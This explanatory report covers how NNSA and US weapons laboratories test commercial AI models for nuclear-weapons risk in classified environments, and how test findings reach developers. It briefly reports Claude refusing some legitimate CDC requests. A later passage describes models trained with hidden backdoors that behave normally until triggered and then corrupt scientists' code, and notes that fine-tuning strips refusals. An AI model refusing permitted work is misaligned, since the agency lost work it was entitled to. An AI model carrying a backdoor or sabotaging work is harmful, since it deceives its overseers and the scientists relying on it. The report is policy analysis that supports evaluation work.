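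Moving files out is much slower. Livermore has no electronic link from its main classified facility to its unclassified one, so operators carry tapes between them. Users need an approved plan for the transfer. They also give their clearance level and a contact in the programme they work for on the access request form, Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025). A classification reviewer then examines every outgoing file. While the file waits, Livermore Computing keeps it in a separate area where users can't see it and nobody outside can alter it.

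This procedure suits a scientist who wants to publish a graph better than it suits a large set of test conversations. One classified phrase is enough to hold back a transcript, and a reviewer has to read the whole transcript to find it. A short summary written for release is much easier to clear.

### Three classified environments

NNSA's tests of Claude, Anthropic's model, are the earliest publicly known use of a leading commercial model in a classified nuclear setting. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April and would test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic said it believed no leading model had been used in a top secret environment before, and that it had drawn on its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare Claude for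 government use.

These statements point to Amazon's Top Secret cloud, though neither names it. Anthropic later wrote only of "a secure environment". AWS built that cloud mainly for intelligence and defence agencies. It has no physical or network connection to Amazon's public cloud, and cleared US citizens support it around the clock. AWS did not make Claude generally available to government customers there until January 2025, so if NNSA tested Claude there in 2024, it must have had an earlier arrangement, which neither side has described.

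Venado, by contrast, belongs to a weapons laboratory, Los Alamos. The supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia chips of a type suited to both AI and scientific simulation, and it opened in 2024 for unclassified science. Los Alamos said in January 2025, when it announced its partnership with OpenAI, that it would move the machine to a classified network. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved and was running o3. NNSA (2025) referred to "o-series reasoning models" in its version of the announcement, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) referred to "advanced reasoning models", so Venado may be running more than one model.

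Venado also serves a different purpose from the Claude tests. Los Alamos wants o3 to help its scientists with work such as studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory also lists work on guardrails against biological threats, but it hasn't said that it has tested whether o3 could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Venado might be a good place for such a test, since the model, the experts and the data are already there.

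The newest of the three is a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, which NNSA (2026) set up with AWS and announced on 30 June 2026. It connects the laboratories with the plants that make weapons parts, so designers and manufacturers can share engineering software, simulations and data analysis. It will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Amazon said the same day that it was giving national laboratory researchers access to leading AI models as part of that programme. Neither Amazon nor NNSA said which models, if any, run in the new cloud, or whether NNSA would use it to test models for nuclear risk.

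| Environment | Operator | Data allowed | Users | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Top Secret cloud | Amazon | Up to Top Secret; no mention of Restricted Data | Intelligence and defence agencies; partners in civilian agencies, research centres and industry | NNSA tests of Claude from April 2024, probably here; general availability of Claude from January 2025 | AWS, Axios |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified; level and category not stated | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories | o3 delivered in May 2025; on a classified network by August 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory, Vox |
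| Secret/Restricted Data cloud | NNSA with Amazon | Restricted Data up to Secret | NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites | Announced 30 June 2026 | NNSA |

A system approved for Top Secret intelligence reports, such as the Amazon cloud, isn't automatically approved for a weapon drawing, even one classified only as Secret. The name of a classified system includes both a level and a category. Levels such as Secret and Top Secret reflect how much damage a leak would do. Categories such as Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons information, reflect what the information is about and which law protects it. Other classified information, called National Security Information, uses the same levels, but officials classify it under an executive order. Livermore's manuals list separate classified networks called iSNSI and iSRD, which by the usual abbreviations are for Secret National Security Information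 and Secret Restricted Data.

### What data the first tests of Claude used

NNSA describes its 2026 cloud as the first "to receive enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, but its staff had been testing Claude for nuclear risk, on and off, since April 2024. Several explanations could reconcile these facts, and the public record doesn't show which is right.

The simplest explanation is that the early tests involved no Restricted Data. Testers could have used National Security Information, such as intelligence about what smugglers or foreign weapons programmes are looking for, or asked unclassified questions on a classified machine as a precaution. Cleared experts can judge an answer without typing anything secret, because they already know whether it is right. But an automated test needs a written answer key, and a key containing weapons secrets must be kept on a machine approved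 for Restricted Data.

A weakness of this explanation is that testers don't control what the model writes, and a single reply could have turned the transcript into Restricted Data. An agency looking for such replies would want permission to store them. Either NNSA had that permission in some form, or it had a plan for cleaning up after such a reply, or its testers avoided the most sensitive subjects.

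The word "enterprise" allows for another explanation. Agencies approve computer systems for particular data, users and purposes, and NNSA could have approved a small part of a cloud for one pilot. The 2026 cloud would still be the first that all its laboratories and plants may use. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* calls it the agency's "first cloud environment", but the NNSA spokesperson it quotes made only the narrower claim about enterprise authorisation. NNSA hasn't explained publicly what the term covers.

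Some testing could also have taken place outside any cloud, on the laboratories' own computers, which have held Restricted Data for decades. NNSA's claim doesn't cover those computers. The reference to AWS makes this less likely for the tests Axios reported but doesn't rule it out for others.

In October 2024, six months after the tests began, the White House memorandum directed NNSA to "seek to develop" the ability to run classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". This suggests that NNSA couldn't yet do this, or couldn't do it quickly and for many models. But it isn't strong evidence about what happened in the pilot, because presidents often order agencies to do things they have already started.

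It is reasonable to conclude that NNSA staff tested Claude in a classified setting from 2024, and that no cloud had general approval for Restricted Data across the agency before 2026. Nuclear weapons experts ran the tests in a top secret environment, but neither that fact nor NNSA's later announcement establishes whether the tests used Restricted Data.

### What the separation costs

A classified network usually has an older model than the public does. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and AWS made it available in the Top Secret cloud about three months later. Los Alamos announced in August 2025 that Venado was running o3, three weeks after OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5. This delay matters little for plutonium research but more for safety testing, because the public may already be using a more capable model by the time the findings arrive.

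The White House memorandum gave NNSA 30 days to finish its initial evaluation of a model, starting when the model became available to the agency "at an appropriate classification level". This deadline does not count the time needed to deliver, install and approve the model.

The developer also can't fix a model remotely. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's ban on its products, though that evidence concerns the Department of War's systems, not NNSA's. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change and that the company can't alter it or shut it down. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement, which the department and the cloud provider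 test before they approve it.

Anthropic can't see what users type into those systems either. The public version of Claude has safeguards that monitor conversations and can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If NNSA's copies are set up similarly, its tests measure what the model itself will output but not whether the public product's safeguards would have stopped the conversation, which a company also needs to know.

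According to the same court record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix it. On a classified network, the company would depend on a customer to report such a failure. The prompt that caused it might also be secret, so an engineer could be told that the model had answered a nuclear question wrongly without seeing the question or the answer.

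Classified versions can also lack features. At launch, AWS's service in the Top Secret cloud did not yet have tools for connecting a model to a collection of documents or for building agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Someone misusing a commercial model could have both, so a test without them may underestimate what the public version can do.

Vox reported that Venado's move to the secure network cut off some ongoing research projects. Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for 2026 so that weapons research and more open science could each have a machine designed for AI.

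### Objections to linking companies and laboratories

Classified networks with no internet connection are hard but not impossible to attack. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers cut off from the internet, probably through a USB drive. Every new model delivered to a laboratory brings another large set of files and supporting software onto the classified network, and any of it could carry something harmful.

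In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz is more worried about the less protected computers around the classified networks, where laboratories and companies prepare data, train models and share results. An intruder who broke into one of these to steal commercial AI secrets might also learn something about nuclear work. Attackers can also target the weakest partner instead of the laboratory. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

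Wentz also sees a danger of escalation. If US officials found foreign hackers in a system shared by an AI company and a weapons laboratory, they might not be able to tell commercial theft from preparation for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. They could respond much more forcefully than to ordinary espionage, though he notes that this prospect could deter some attackers. He cites no breach that came through one of these partnerships. Much of his argument concerns systems for sharing scientific data with industry, which would handle far less sensitive material than NNSA's new cloud.

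NNSA wants to use that cloud to join scattered sites into a single digital system, which makes need-to-know harder to enforce. A spy with a valid login could reach more information as more sites join. An AI model with access to many files would add to the problem if it combined facts from documents that the user wasn't supposed to see together. NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries between its users but hasn't described them. Vox reported after a visit in January 2026 that Los Alamos still keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes instead of an accessible network.

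The model itself could also be a threat. A developer, or a spy on its staff, could train a model to behave normally until it met a particular trigger. Without a network connection, such a model couldn't send secrets out, but it could still put errors into a scientist's code or calculations. The Department of War raised the possibility of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, then conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The concession helps Anthropic but doesn't show that such models are safe to use in weapons work. The department tests models before use with prompts that resemble real tasks, which could easily miss a rare trigger.

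### NNSA's case for commercial clouds

Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, defends commercial clouds mainly on grounds of speed. At an AWS conference on the day of the announcement, he said that his agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that industry now invests far more in AI than the government does. FedScoop quotes him as saying, "We can no longer have a five- to seven-year procurement cycle". He argued that industry would have moved on by the time the government finished building its own system. A cloud provider replaces its equipment continually, so the government gets newer equipment without running a new procurement each time.

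Security is also an argument for his position. Scientists who lack good tools on the classified network have a reason to work outside it more. A shared cloud could also reduce the need to move files between sites, and Amazon can spread the cost of protecting its data centres over many customers. Critics can answer that a flaw in the shared system would affect all the sites at once.

Williams's argument is stronger for computing equipment than for AI models. A cloud provider can install new chips in a classified data centre, but a new model still has to be delivered and approved before anyone can use it. For nuclear testing, a commercial cloud will therefore keep pace with industry only if NNSA can approve models nearly as fast as companies release them. NNSA hasn't published how long approval takes.

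## How laboratory staff test a model for nuclear risk

Claude is the only commercial model for which there is public evidence that NNSA tested it for nuclear weapons risk. Almost all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published a question, a score or a test plan. The dates of the testing are fairly clear, but outsiders have to infer the method from the White House's instructions to NNSA and from Anthropic's tests for biological risk, whose methods NNSA adapted.

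### The tests of Claude since 2024

Anthropic gives two dates for the start of its work with NNSA. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) dates the formal partnership to February 2024. But when Anthropic announced its part in the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, a 2025 event where national laboratory scientists tried out AI models, it dated the first evaluation in a Top Secret environment to April 2024. Most likely, the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April. That fits the March release of Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model NNSA tested. This isn't certain, because Anthropic also wrote in August 2025 that it had "partnered" with NNSA in April 2024.

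The tests moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Some accounts may say the pilot was extended to that date, but Axios corrected its story on this point to say only that the pilot runs through February.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported in March 2025 that NNSA was evaluating Claude in a classified environment. By August, NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude, which means testing it by trying to draw harmful help out of it. They had used what they learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, the warning signs of a concerning nuclear conversation, and Anthropic said the evaluations were still going on. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership also aimed to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. A test for that purpose would assess whether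 officials can rely on the model, rather than whether the public version could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic says it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on partners for them, but it hasn't named any model that NNSA tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card of more than 200 pages, in which the nuclear section is a single paragraph about the partnership. Anthropic doesn't say there whether NNSA tested the model before its release, or at all. The same year, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*).

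It is also unclear who did the testing. Anthropic usually credits "NNSA staff", but has also thanked the Energy Department's national laboratories. NNSA's own employees mostly manage and oversee programmes, while the people who design weapons work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so any test that needed a designer's judgement probably involved laboratory staff.

### From an imagined adversary to a score

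In its October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the White House told NNSA to build automated tests, update them regularly, and develop an interface through which people could red-team a model themselves. NNSA had 120 days, until late February 2025, which was about when the Claude pilot was due to finish. NNSA hasn't reported how much of this work it carried out.

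Anthropic says it shared its methods for identifying and reducing risks in other weapons domains, and that NNSA adapted them to nuclear risk. Anthropic's published biology tests are therefore the best available guide to how NNSA might test a model, though outsiders don't know how much NNSA changed the methods.

Testers must first decide whom the model might be helping. Anthropic considers two adversaries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a moderately resourced state programme. A small group without nuclear material needs help getting some, while a state that already has material may need help only with the design. NNSA hasn't said which adversaries it considers. The memorandum directed it to use classified threat information, which presumably includes intelligence about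 real adversaries. Wendin Smith, who spoke to Axios about the tests for NNSA in 2024, was its senior official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so her office had reason to think about both terrorists and states.

The choice of adversary can also mean that a test does not involve weapons design at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises workshops that the Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, held with a Vienna disarmament centre in 2025. The participants avoided classified information by leaving out weapons development and looking only at theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants. They worried that a model could work out a plant's layout or weak points from scattered public records, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Physics questions alone would not test for these abilities.

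Staff then write the questions. For one of its biology tests, Anthropic used 33 questions written by staff with biosecurity experience at Deloitte, a consultancy. Novices, people with a relevant degree and people with a relevant doctorate had already answered them, and outside experts graded the model's answers using a separate marking guide for each question. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten expert answers on at least 27 questions. In 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4 had beaten them on 17, but it considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. Other biology tests require the model to complete a long task with many steps, because real projects usually fail at a few difficult points.

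NNSA later gave Anthropic examples of its prompts, so it has written at least some. The people who write them have the advantage of knowing where real weapons programmes got stuck. NNSA hasn't said how many questions it uses, or whether weapons scientists have taken the test to provide a baseline.

Because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training that makes a model turn down harmful requests. It ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Opus 4.6 and reported the highest score among them. Slower tests with human participants used an early helpful-only version. Testers also need results from the ordinary version, because that is the one the public can use. If the helpful-only version answers a question and the public version doesn't, the danger depends on how easily someone could trick the public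 version into answering, or steal the weights and retrain them.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said which kind of version NNSA tested. Axios said the aim was to make sure Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which suggests NNSA tested the ordinary version. The memorandum, however, called for tests after fine-tuning where appropriate, and even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

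Someone has to judge the model's replies. For one test of Claude Opus 4, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity talked with several helpful-only versions over two days, then wrote a report on whether releasing the model would help specialists develop new biological threats. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 noticed that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence, so they could not tell from its tone whether it was right. In nuclear tests, cleared staff can check replies against the classified record. Anthropic says the government did the nuclear red-teaming itself because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive.

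They also have to decide how to score a model that is right only some of the time. On a set of biology questions whose answers are hard to verify, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic counted only its best answer out of 30 attempts. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an adversary wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was correct. This reasoning is even stronger for a small group asking about nuclear weapons, because the information needed to check the answers is secret. It is weaker for a state whose own physicists and laboratories could check some of the answers, so the best score may be the better measure of risk in that case.

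Finally, testers need to know what the model adds to what is already public. Anthropic's biology trials compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Its policy measures success against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. If the company instead compared each model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a large risk without causing alarm.

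NNSA hasn't said whether it makes such a comparison. Its staff could make a more precise one than Anthropic can, because they can look up whether a correct statement has been declassified, has appeared in public while remaining officially secret, or has never been published. Statements that are public but still officially secret are the hardest to assess, because a model that reliably picked them out from false versions would add to the public record. Anthropic gives its models search tools when it tests their knowledge, but a model on the isolated network can't search the web, so testers would have to supply a collection of documents or run that part of the test elsewhere.

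### What the company hands over

Both models that NNSA is said to have tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were public by the time Axios reported the pilot. Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale when testing began in April 2024. NNSA may have received other models before their release, but there is no public evidence of it. In August 2024, however, NIST, the US standards agency, announced agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

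Testing a model after its release can still lead to better safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. If the test takes place before release, the company may keep changing the model until the last few weeks, so the tested version may differ from the released one. Anthropic dealt with this in its biology trials for Opus 4.6 by testing an early version, then using automated tests to check that its relevant abilities were comparable to those of the released model. NNSA could do the same if Anthropic gave it both versions.

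The company's staff can also help testers, because they know which instructions and tools bring out a model's best work. For the biology tests, they studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to fix them. A weapons scientist who is new to language models could easily conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed a better prompt. On a classified test, uncleared engineers can offer only general advice. Cleared employees could help more directly, but Anthropic hasn't said whether any of its staff took part in the sessions. The help it has described consists of sharing its methods and working with AWS to prepare Claude for government use.

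Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published their agreement, so the terms that protect the company's trade secrets are unknown. Federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and it lets agencies withhold confidential business information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Laboratory staff mostly work for contractors, so their obligations depend more on the contract. National laboratories often use a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard form that bars them from disclosing trade secrets a company brings to a project and lets the parties keep joint results confidential for up to five years. It isn't known whether Anthropic has one.

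Where the model runs also affects how much testers can learn about it. A tester using a cloud service normally sends prompts and receives replies without handling the weights. When OpenAI delivered o3 for Venado, the weights went onto a laboratory's own computer, so protecting them depended on the laboratory's security as well as its promises. Developers have another reason to care about the terms, because the weapons laboratories work with several of them at once and could learn the strengths and weaknesses of competing products.

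### Los Alamos, OpenAI and other developers

When Los Alamos announced the Venado partnership in January 2025, it said earlier projects with OpenAI had "improved AI safety" and assessed the reasoning of o1 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory gave no results and didn't say what the safety work covered.

The only joint evaluations that OpenAI and Los Alamos have described in any detail are about biology. OpenAI announced in July 2024 that the laboratory's bioscience division would study how well GPT-4o could help people with practical laboratory tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the evaluations looked at how scientists could safely use models that handle images as well as text, and were meant to be more realistic than tests based on text alone. The same month, Ethan Romero-Severson, a Los Alamos scientist, and colleagues published *Measuring skill-based uplift from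 AI in a real biological laboratory*. The study covers the same subject, but OpenAI's account doesn't name it.

Outsiders can learn little about nuclear risk from this work, but it shows that a weapons laboratory can study what people achieve with a model as well as what the model writes. A nuclear version would be much harder to run. Novices can practise harmless biology on a laboratory bench, but they have no harmless way to practise building a nuclear weapon, and uncleared volunteers couldn't be told whether their plans would work.

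Public documents contain even less information about other developers. The Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* states that NNSA leads the government's testing of "frontier AI models" for nuclear and radiological risk, but doesn't name the models. They could be several companies' models or successive versions of Claude. Weapons laboratories also support model testing unrelated to weapons. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform that Lawrence Livermore helped build, where utilities and other energy organisations can upload models and attack them to see whether they leak data or are easy to manipulate.

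The lack of published results for other companies' models doesn't show that NNSA has tested only Claude, because the industry is cautious about publishing in this field. In *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and promises to release material only after experts have reviewed it.

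### Whether a model without secrets is worth testing

In Matthew Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the whole exercise. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she says, a safeguard has nothing to hold back. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as security theatre.

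On this view, testing a model that lacks the necessary data also proves little. The model will be unable to give dangerous answers whether the test is thorough or shallow, so the result doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions. Yet Anthropic can advertise its product as safe because it passed a test it was very unlikely to fail.

Her premise may not be entirely true. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages, non-public data from third parties and conversations from users who had agreed to share them, among other material. Some nuclear secrets have reached the public by mistake, like the reports found on the open shelves at Los Alamos during the *Progressive* case. After Congress ordered a search in 1998, Department of Energy reviewers found thousands of pages containing nuclear weapons secrets among records already open at the National Archives. An AI company can't reliably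 recognise such pages in its training data, so testing by cleared staff is one of the few ways to find out whether a model has learned secrets from them.

More importantly, a model may be able to work out things it never read. CITP notes that Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate whose bomb design the government classified, described himself as a below-average physics student. He worked from public sources, as did the young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. A model could do something similar by combining facts from scattered sources, finding contradictions between published accounts, and calculating which account is right. If it can, the absence of secrets from its training data offers much less protection than Khlaaf suggests.

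These precedents have limits, because nobody built Phillips's design and the Livermore team had the laboratory's experimental results to help them. Some of what weapons laboratories know comes from measurements, which a model may be able to estimate but can't obtain by reasoning. Khlaaf's objection is strongest for this kind of knowledge and weakest for errors in the public record that someone with enough skill in physics could correct.

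Evidence from biology suggests that models can add something to public sources. In small trials that Anthropic described in March 2025, people with access to a recent Claude model seemed to write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a later trial with Opus 4.6, participants with the model did about twice as well on creative biology tasks as those without it, but experts didn't broadly consider any single plan likely to succeed. Biology has a large open literature and relatively few official secrets, so these results can't establish how well a model would do in a field where the most useful documents are secret.

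Like OpenAI and xAI, the Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear material is hard to get. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear plants and storage sites may deserve more attention than testing models. This advice addresses the risk from terrorists better than the risk from states.

NNSA could test Khlaaf's objection directly. Its staff would choose questions whose answers are missing, disputed or wrong in the open literature, and put them to three groups: people using the model, similar people using only public sources, and weapons scientists. Good scores from the weapons scientists would show that the questions can detect real knowledge. If the people using the model then scored poorly, Khlaaf would be right that this model could reveal little, but wrong that the test proved nothing. If they clearly beat the people using only public sources, her claim about training data would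 be wrong. NNSA would need to repeat the test as models improve, because a result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, is weak evidence about models that reason much better.

NNSA may already have such results. It could easily announce that a model added nothing to public sources, but revealing that a commercial model answers secret questions correctly would direct people who want to build a bomb to that model.

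## What test findings a company may receive

Only one public sentence describes what NNSA tells a company after testing its model. It appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which says NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic" to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. It says that it doesn't publish NNSA's results but that they inform safety measures it develops with the agency.

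Anthropic doesn't explain what it means by "metrics" or "guidance". A metric is most naturally read as a number, such as a score, and guidance as advice about what to watch for. With nuclear weapons, the outside testers have the complete assessment and Anthropic gets an extract. In biology, Anthropic has the complete assessment and shares it with the outside partners who test its models, though it keeps some thresholds and results from the public.

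### How the statement changed

Anthropic kept the statement almost word for word until February 2026. After that, it no longer appears where the company reports its weapons results.

| Model | Date | What Anthropic says about NNSA's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | The full statement |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | The same statement without a repeated word, plus a link to Anthropic's announcement of its nuclear safeguard |
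| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The same statement, with "US" for "U.S." |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Nothing in the weapons section, which covers only chemical and biological weapons |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No nuclear heading in the table of contents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Nothing in Anthropic's online summary of its weapons results |

The most likely reason is that Anthropic changed its rules. In May 2025, it had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced those rules on 24 February, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the new weapons thresholds as chemical and biological. The Mythos Preview card was the first under the new policy. President Trump's 2026 order that agencies stop using Anthropic's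 products could also have played a part.

The testing itself may have continued. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic still says that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model in areas that include nuclear risk, and that it used their results in its overall assessment. It doesn't name the groups there or give a nuclear result. The entry for Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from the short model summaries that Anthropic (2026) publishes online, which can easily omit a paragraph from the full card.

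The change matters even if NNSA still sends the same findings, because under the old policy a bad nuclear result could in principle have pushed a model over a published threshold that required stronger safeguards. The thresholds Anthropic applies in its newer cards don't name nuclear weapons. The closest one covers models that could automate the work of large research teams, and it lists weapons development among the fields where such automation would be dangerous. A model could give real help to a weapons programme long before it reached that threshold.

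### Which findings are safest to share

As a harmless example, suppose a bakery wants to know whether an AI model could help a rival copy its secret recipe for ginger biscuits. It gives the model 200 true-or-false statements about the recipe and marks the answers. The table ranks what the bakery could then tell the AI company, from most to least shareable. The ranking is an inference from the classification rules, since NNSA has published no such list.

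| Finding | What the bakery would say | What the company can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | "The model would be little help to a rival" | Decide whether it needs stronger safeguards | Almost nothing about the recipe |
| Total score | "140 out of 200" | Compare one model with the next | Usually very little |
| Topic to watch | "Look out for questions about resting the dough" | Aim a safeguard at the topic | That resting the dough matters |
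| Graded answer | "Your model is right that the dough rests overnight" | Find the replies it must block | Whether a particular statement is true |
| Reason an answer is wrong | "No, the dough rests for two hours" | Very little that would make the model safer | The secret itself |

The last entry is the easiest to understand, because an explanation of a mistake normally contains the correction. Even a one-word grade confirming a correct answer is as sensitive as the fact itself, because the company already has its model's answer and needs only to know that it is right. Officials may not comment on competing press accounts of a secret for the same reason.

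Marking an answer wrong can reveal as much as marking it right. If a statement must be either true or false, marking it false reveals the correct answer. Marking a longer reply wrong shows only that it contains an error, but that could still help a weapons programme avoid years of work on an approach that fails.

Some nuclear findings don't fit this order. A grade on a question about basic physics is probably unclassified. A topic can be secret if nobody outside the laboratories knows that it matters. An overall judgement that a commercial model gets weapons secrets right can also be too sensitive to release.

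Anthropic's biology tests show how much a tester can report without giving details. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Anthropic had said beforehand that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model could help with known weapons, and that a 4 from at least a third of the experts would be a sign that it could plausibly help with new ones. The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. NNSA could report on the same scale without quoting the model's replies.

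In another trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and graders checked it for 18 errors, each of which would have made the procedure fail. On average, they found 4.3. A nuclear tester could publish a similar average, but its list of errors would reveal the steps where weapons projects fail, and even the number of errors on the list might be a small clue.

### Why one total is safer than 200 grades

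The bakery's test also shows, in numbers, why a "high-level metric" is easier to release than a marked exam paper. In this illustration, which is not NNSA's procedure, the AI company has the 200 statements and its model's replies, but only the bakery has the answer key.

One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Someone who knows nothing about the recipe faces 2^200 possible answer keys. If the bakery marks each reply right or wrong, the 200 grades carry up to 200 bits, and the company can work out the whole key. If the bakery reports only the total, which can take 201 values from 0 to 200, the company learns at most log2(201), or about 7.7 bits, on average. If the model was only guessing, most totals would fall near 100, and the average would drop to about 4.9 bits.

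These limits are averages, and an unusual total reveals more. A score of 140 leaves about 7 × 10^51 possible answer keys. A score of 190 leaves about 2 × 10^16, and the company can be 95% confident in any one of the model's answers. A score of 200 leaves only one possible key. Totals therefore become more sensitive to share as models improve.

A company can also learn more from repeated totals. Suppose the model scored 140 out of 200, and one of its answers was that the dough rests overnight. The company reverses that answer, leaves the other 199 unchanged and asks for a new total. If the score rises to 141, the dough doesn't rest overnight. If it falls to 139, it does. The difference between the two totals reveals the grade for that answer, though neither total does so alone. By doing this for 199 answers, one at a time, the company can work out all 200 grades from 200 totals, including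 the original. It finds the last grade by subtracting the other correct answers from the original score.

It can go faster by changing answers in carefully chosen batches. The problem is equivalent to a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with a scale, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in 1963. Methods from the 1960s need roughly 70 totals for 200 statements. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 27, because 26 totals carry at most 199 of the 200 bits needed.

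A company could do this unintentionally. Developers test many versions of each model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, and two versions may give the same answers to nearly every question. If a tester reported an exact total score for each version, and the company could ask the versions the same questions itself, it could compare their answers and work out some of the grades.

The simplest defence is to keep the questions and replies from the company, so it can't match them with the totals. The tester can also write new questions for each version or limit how many scores it gives out. Rounding scores to the nearest ten helps less than it seems to, because the company can keep changing answers until the rounded score jumps, after which a single change is often enough to move it back. NNSA hasn't said which of these precautions it takes, if any.

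### How a finding gets released

Before a company receives a test finding, a classification reviewer checks it against the official guides, as with any file leaving a classified computer. The guides are largely secret, so the company can't predict the result.

The reviewer also has to consider the facts together, because under the executive order on National Security Information and the Department of Energy's own practice, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if combining them reveals something new. A list of individually harmless topics, for example, might show how a weapons programme divides up its work. A series of scores could raise the same problem, as the bakery's totals did.

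If the text contains secrets, its author can remove detail until the reviewer accepts it. The author might replace an exact score with "low" or "moderate", or the name of a component with a broad subject. Most classified documents have a marking on every paragraph, so the author can see which ones are safe to reuse. The rules don't require these markings in documents that contain Restricted Data, so those documents may not show which paragraphs are safe.

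Findings that fail the review may stay secret indefinitely. National Security Information generally becomes eligible for automatic declassification after 25 years, but Restricted Data stays secret until the government decides to release it.

The government can still restrict a finding that passes the review by marking it as controlled unclassified information, which it may share only with approved recipients. President Obama created this category in 2010 to replace agencies' confusing mix of labels. It includes certain unclassified details about nuclear weapons and plants, which the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy protect if their release could help someone illegally make a weapon, steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant.

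This middle category would suit an AI company well, because staff need a legitimate reason to read such a document but not a clearance. The company has to store the document on computers that meet government security standards. The sender can add further limits, such as barring foreign citizens, which could exclude many of the company's engineers. The company would also have to keep the text out of its models' training data. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said whether the metrics and guidance carry these markings.

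### Cleared and uncleared colleagues

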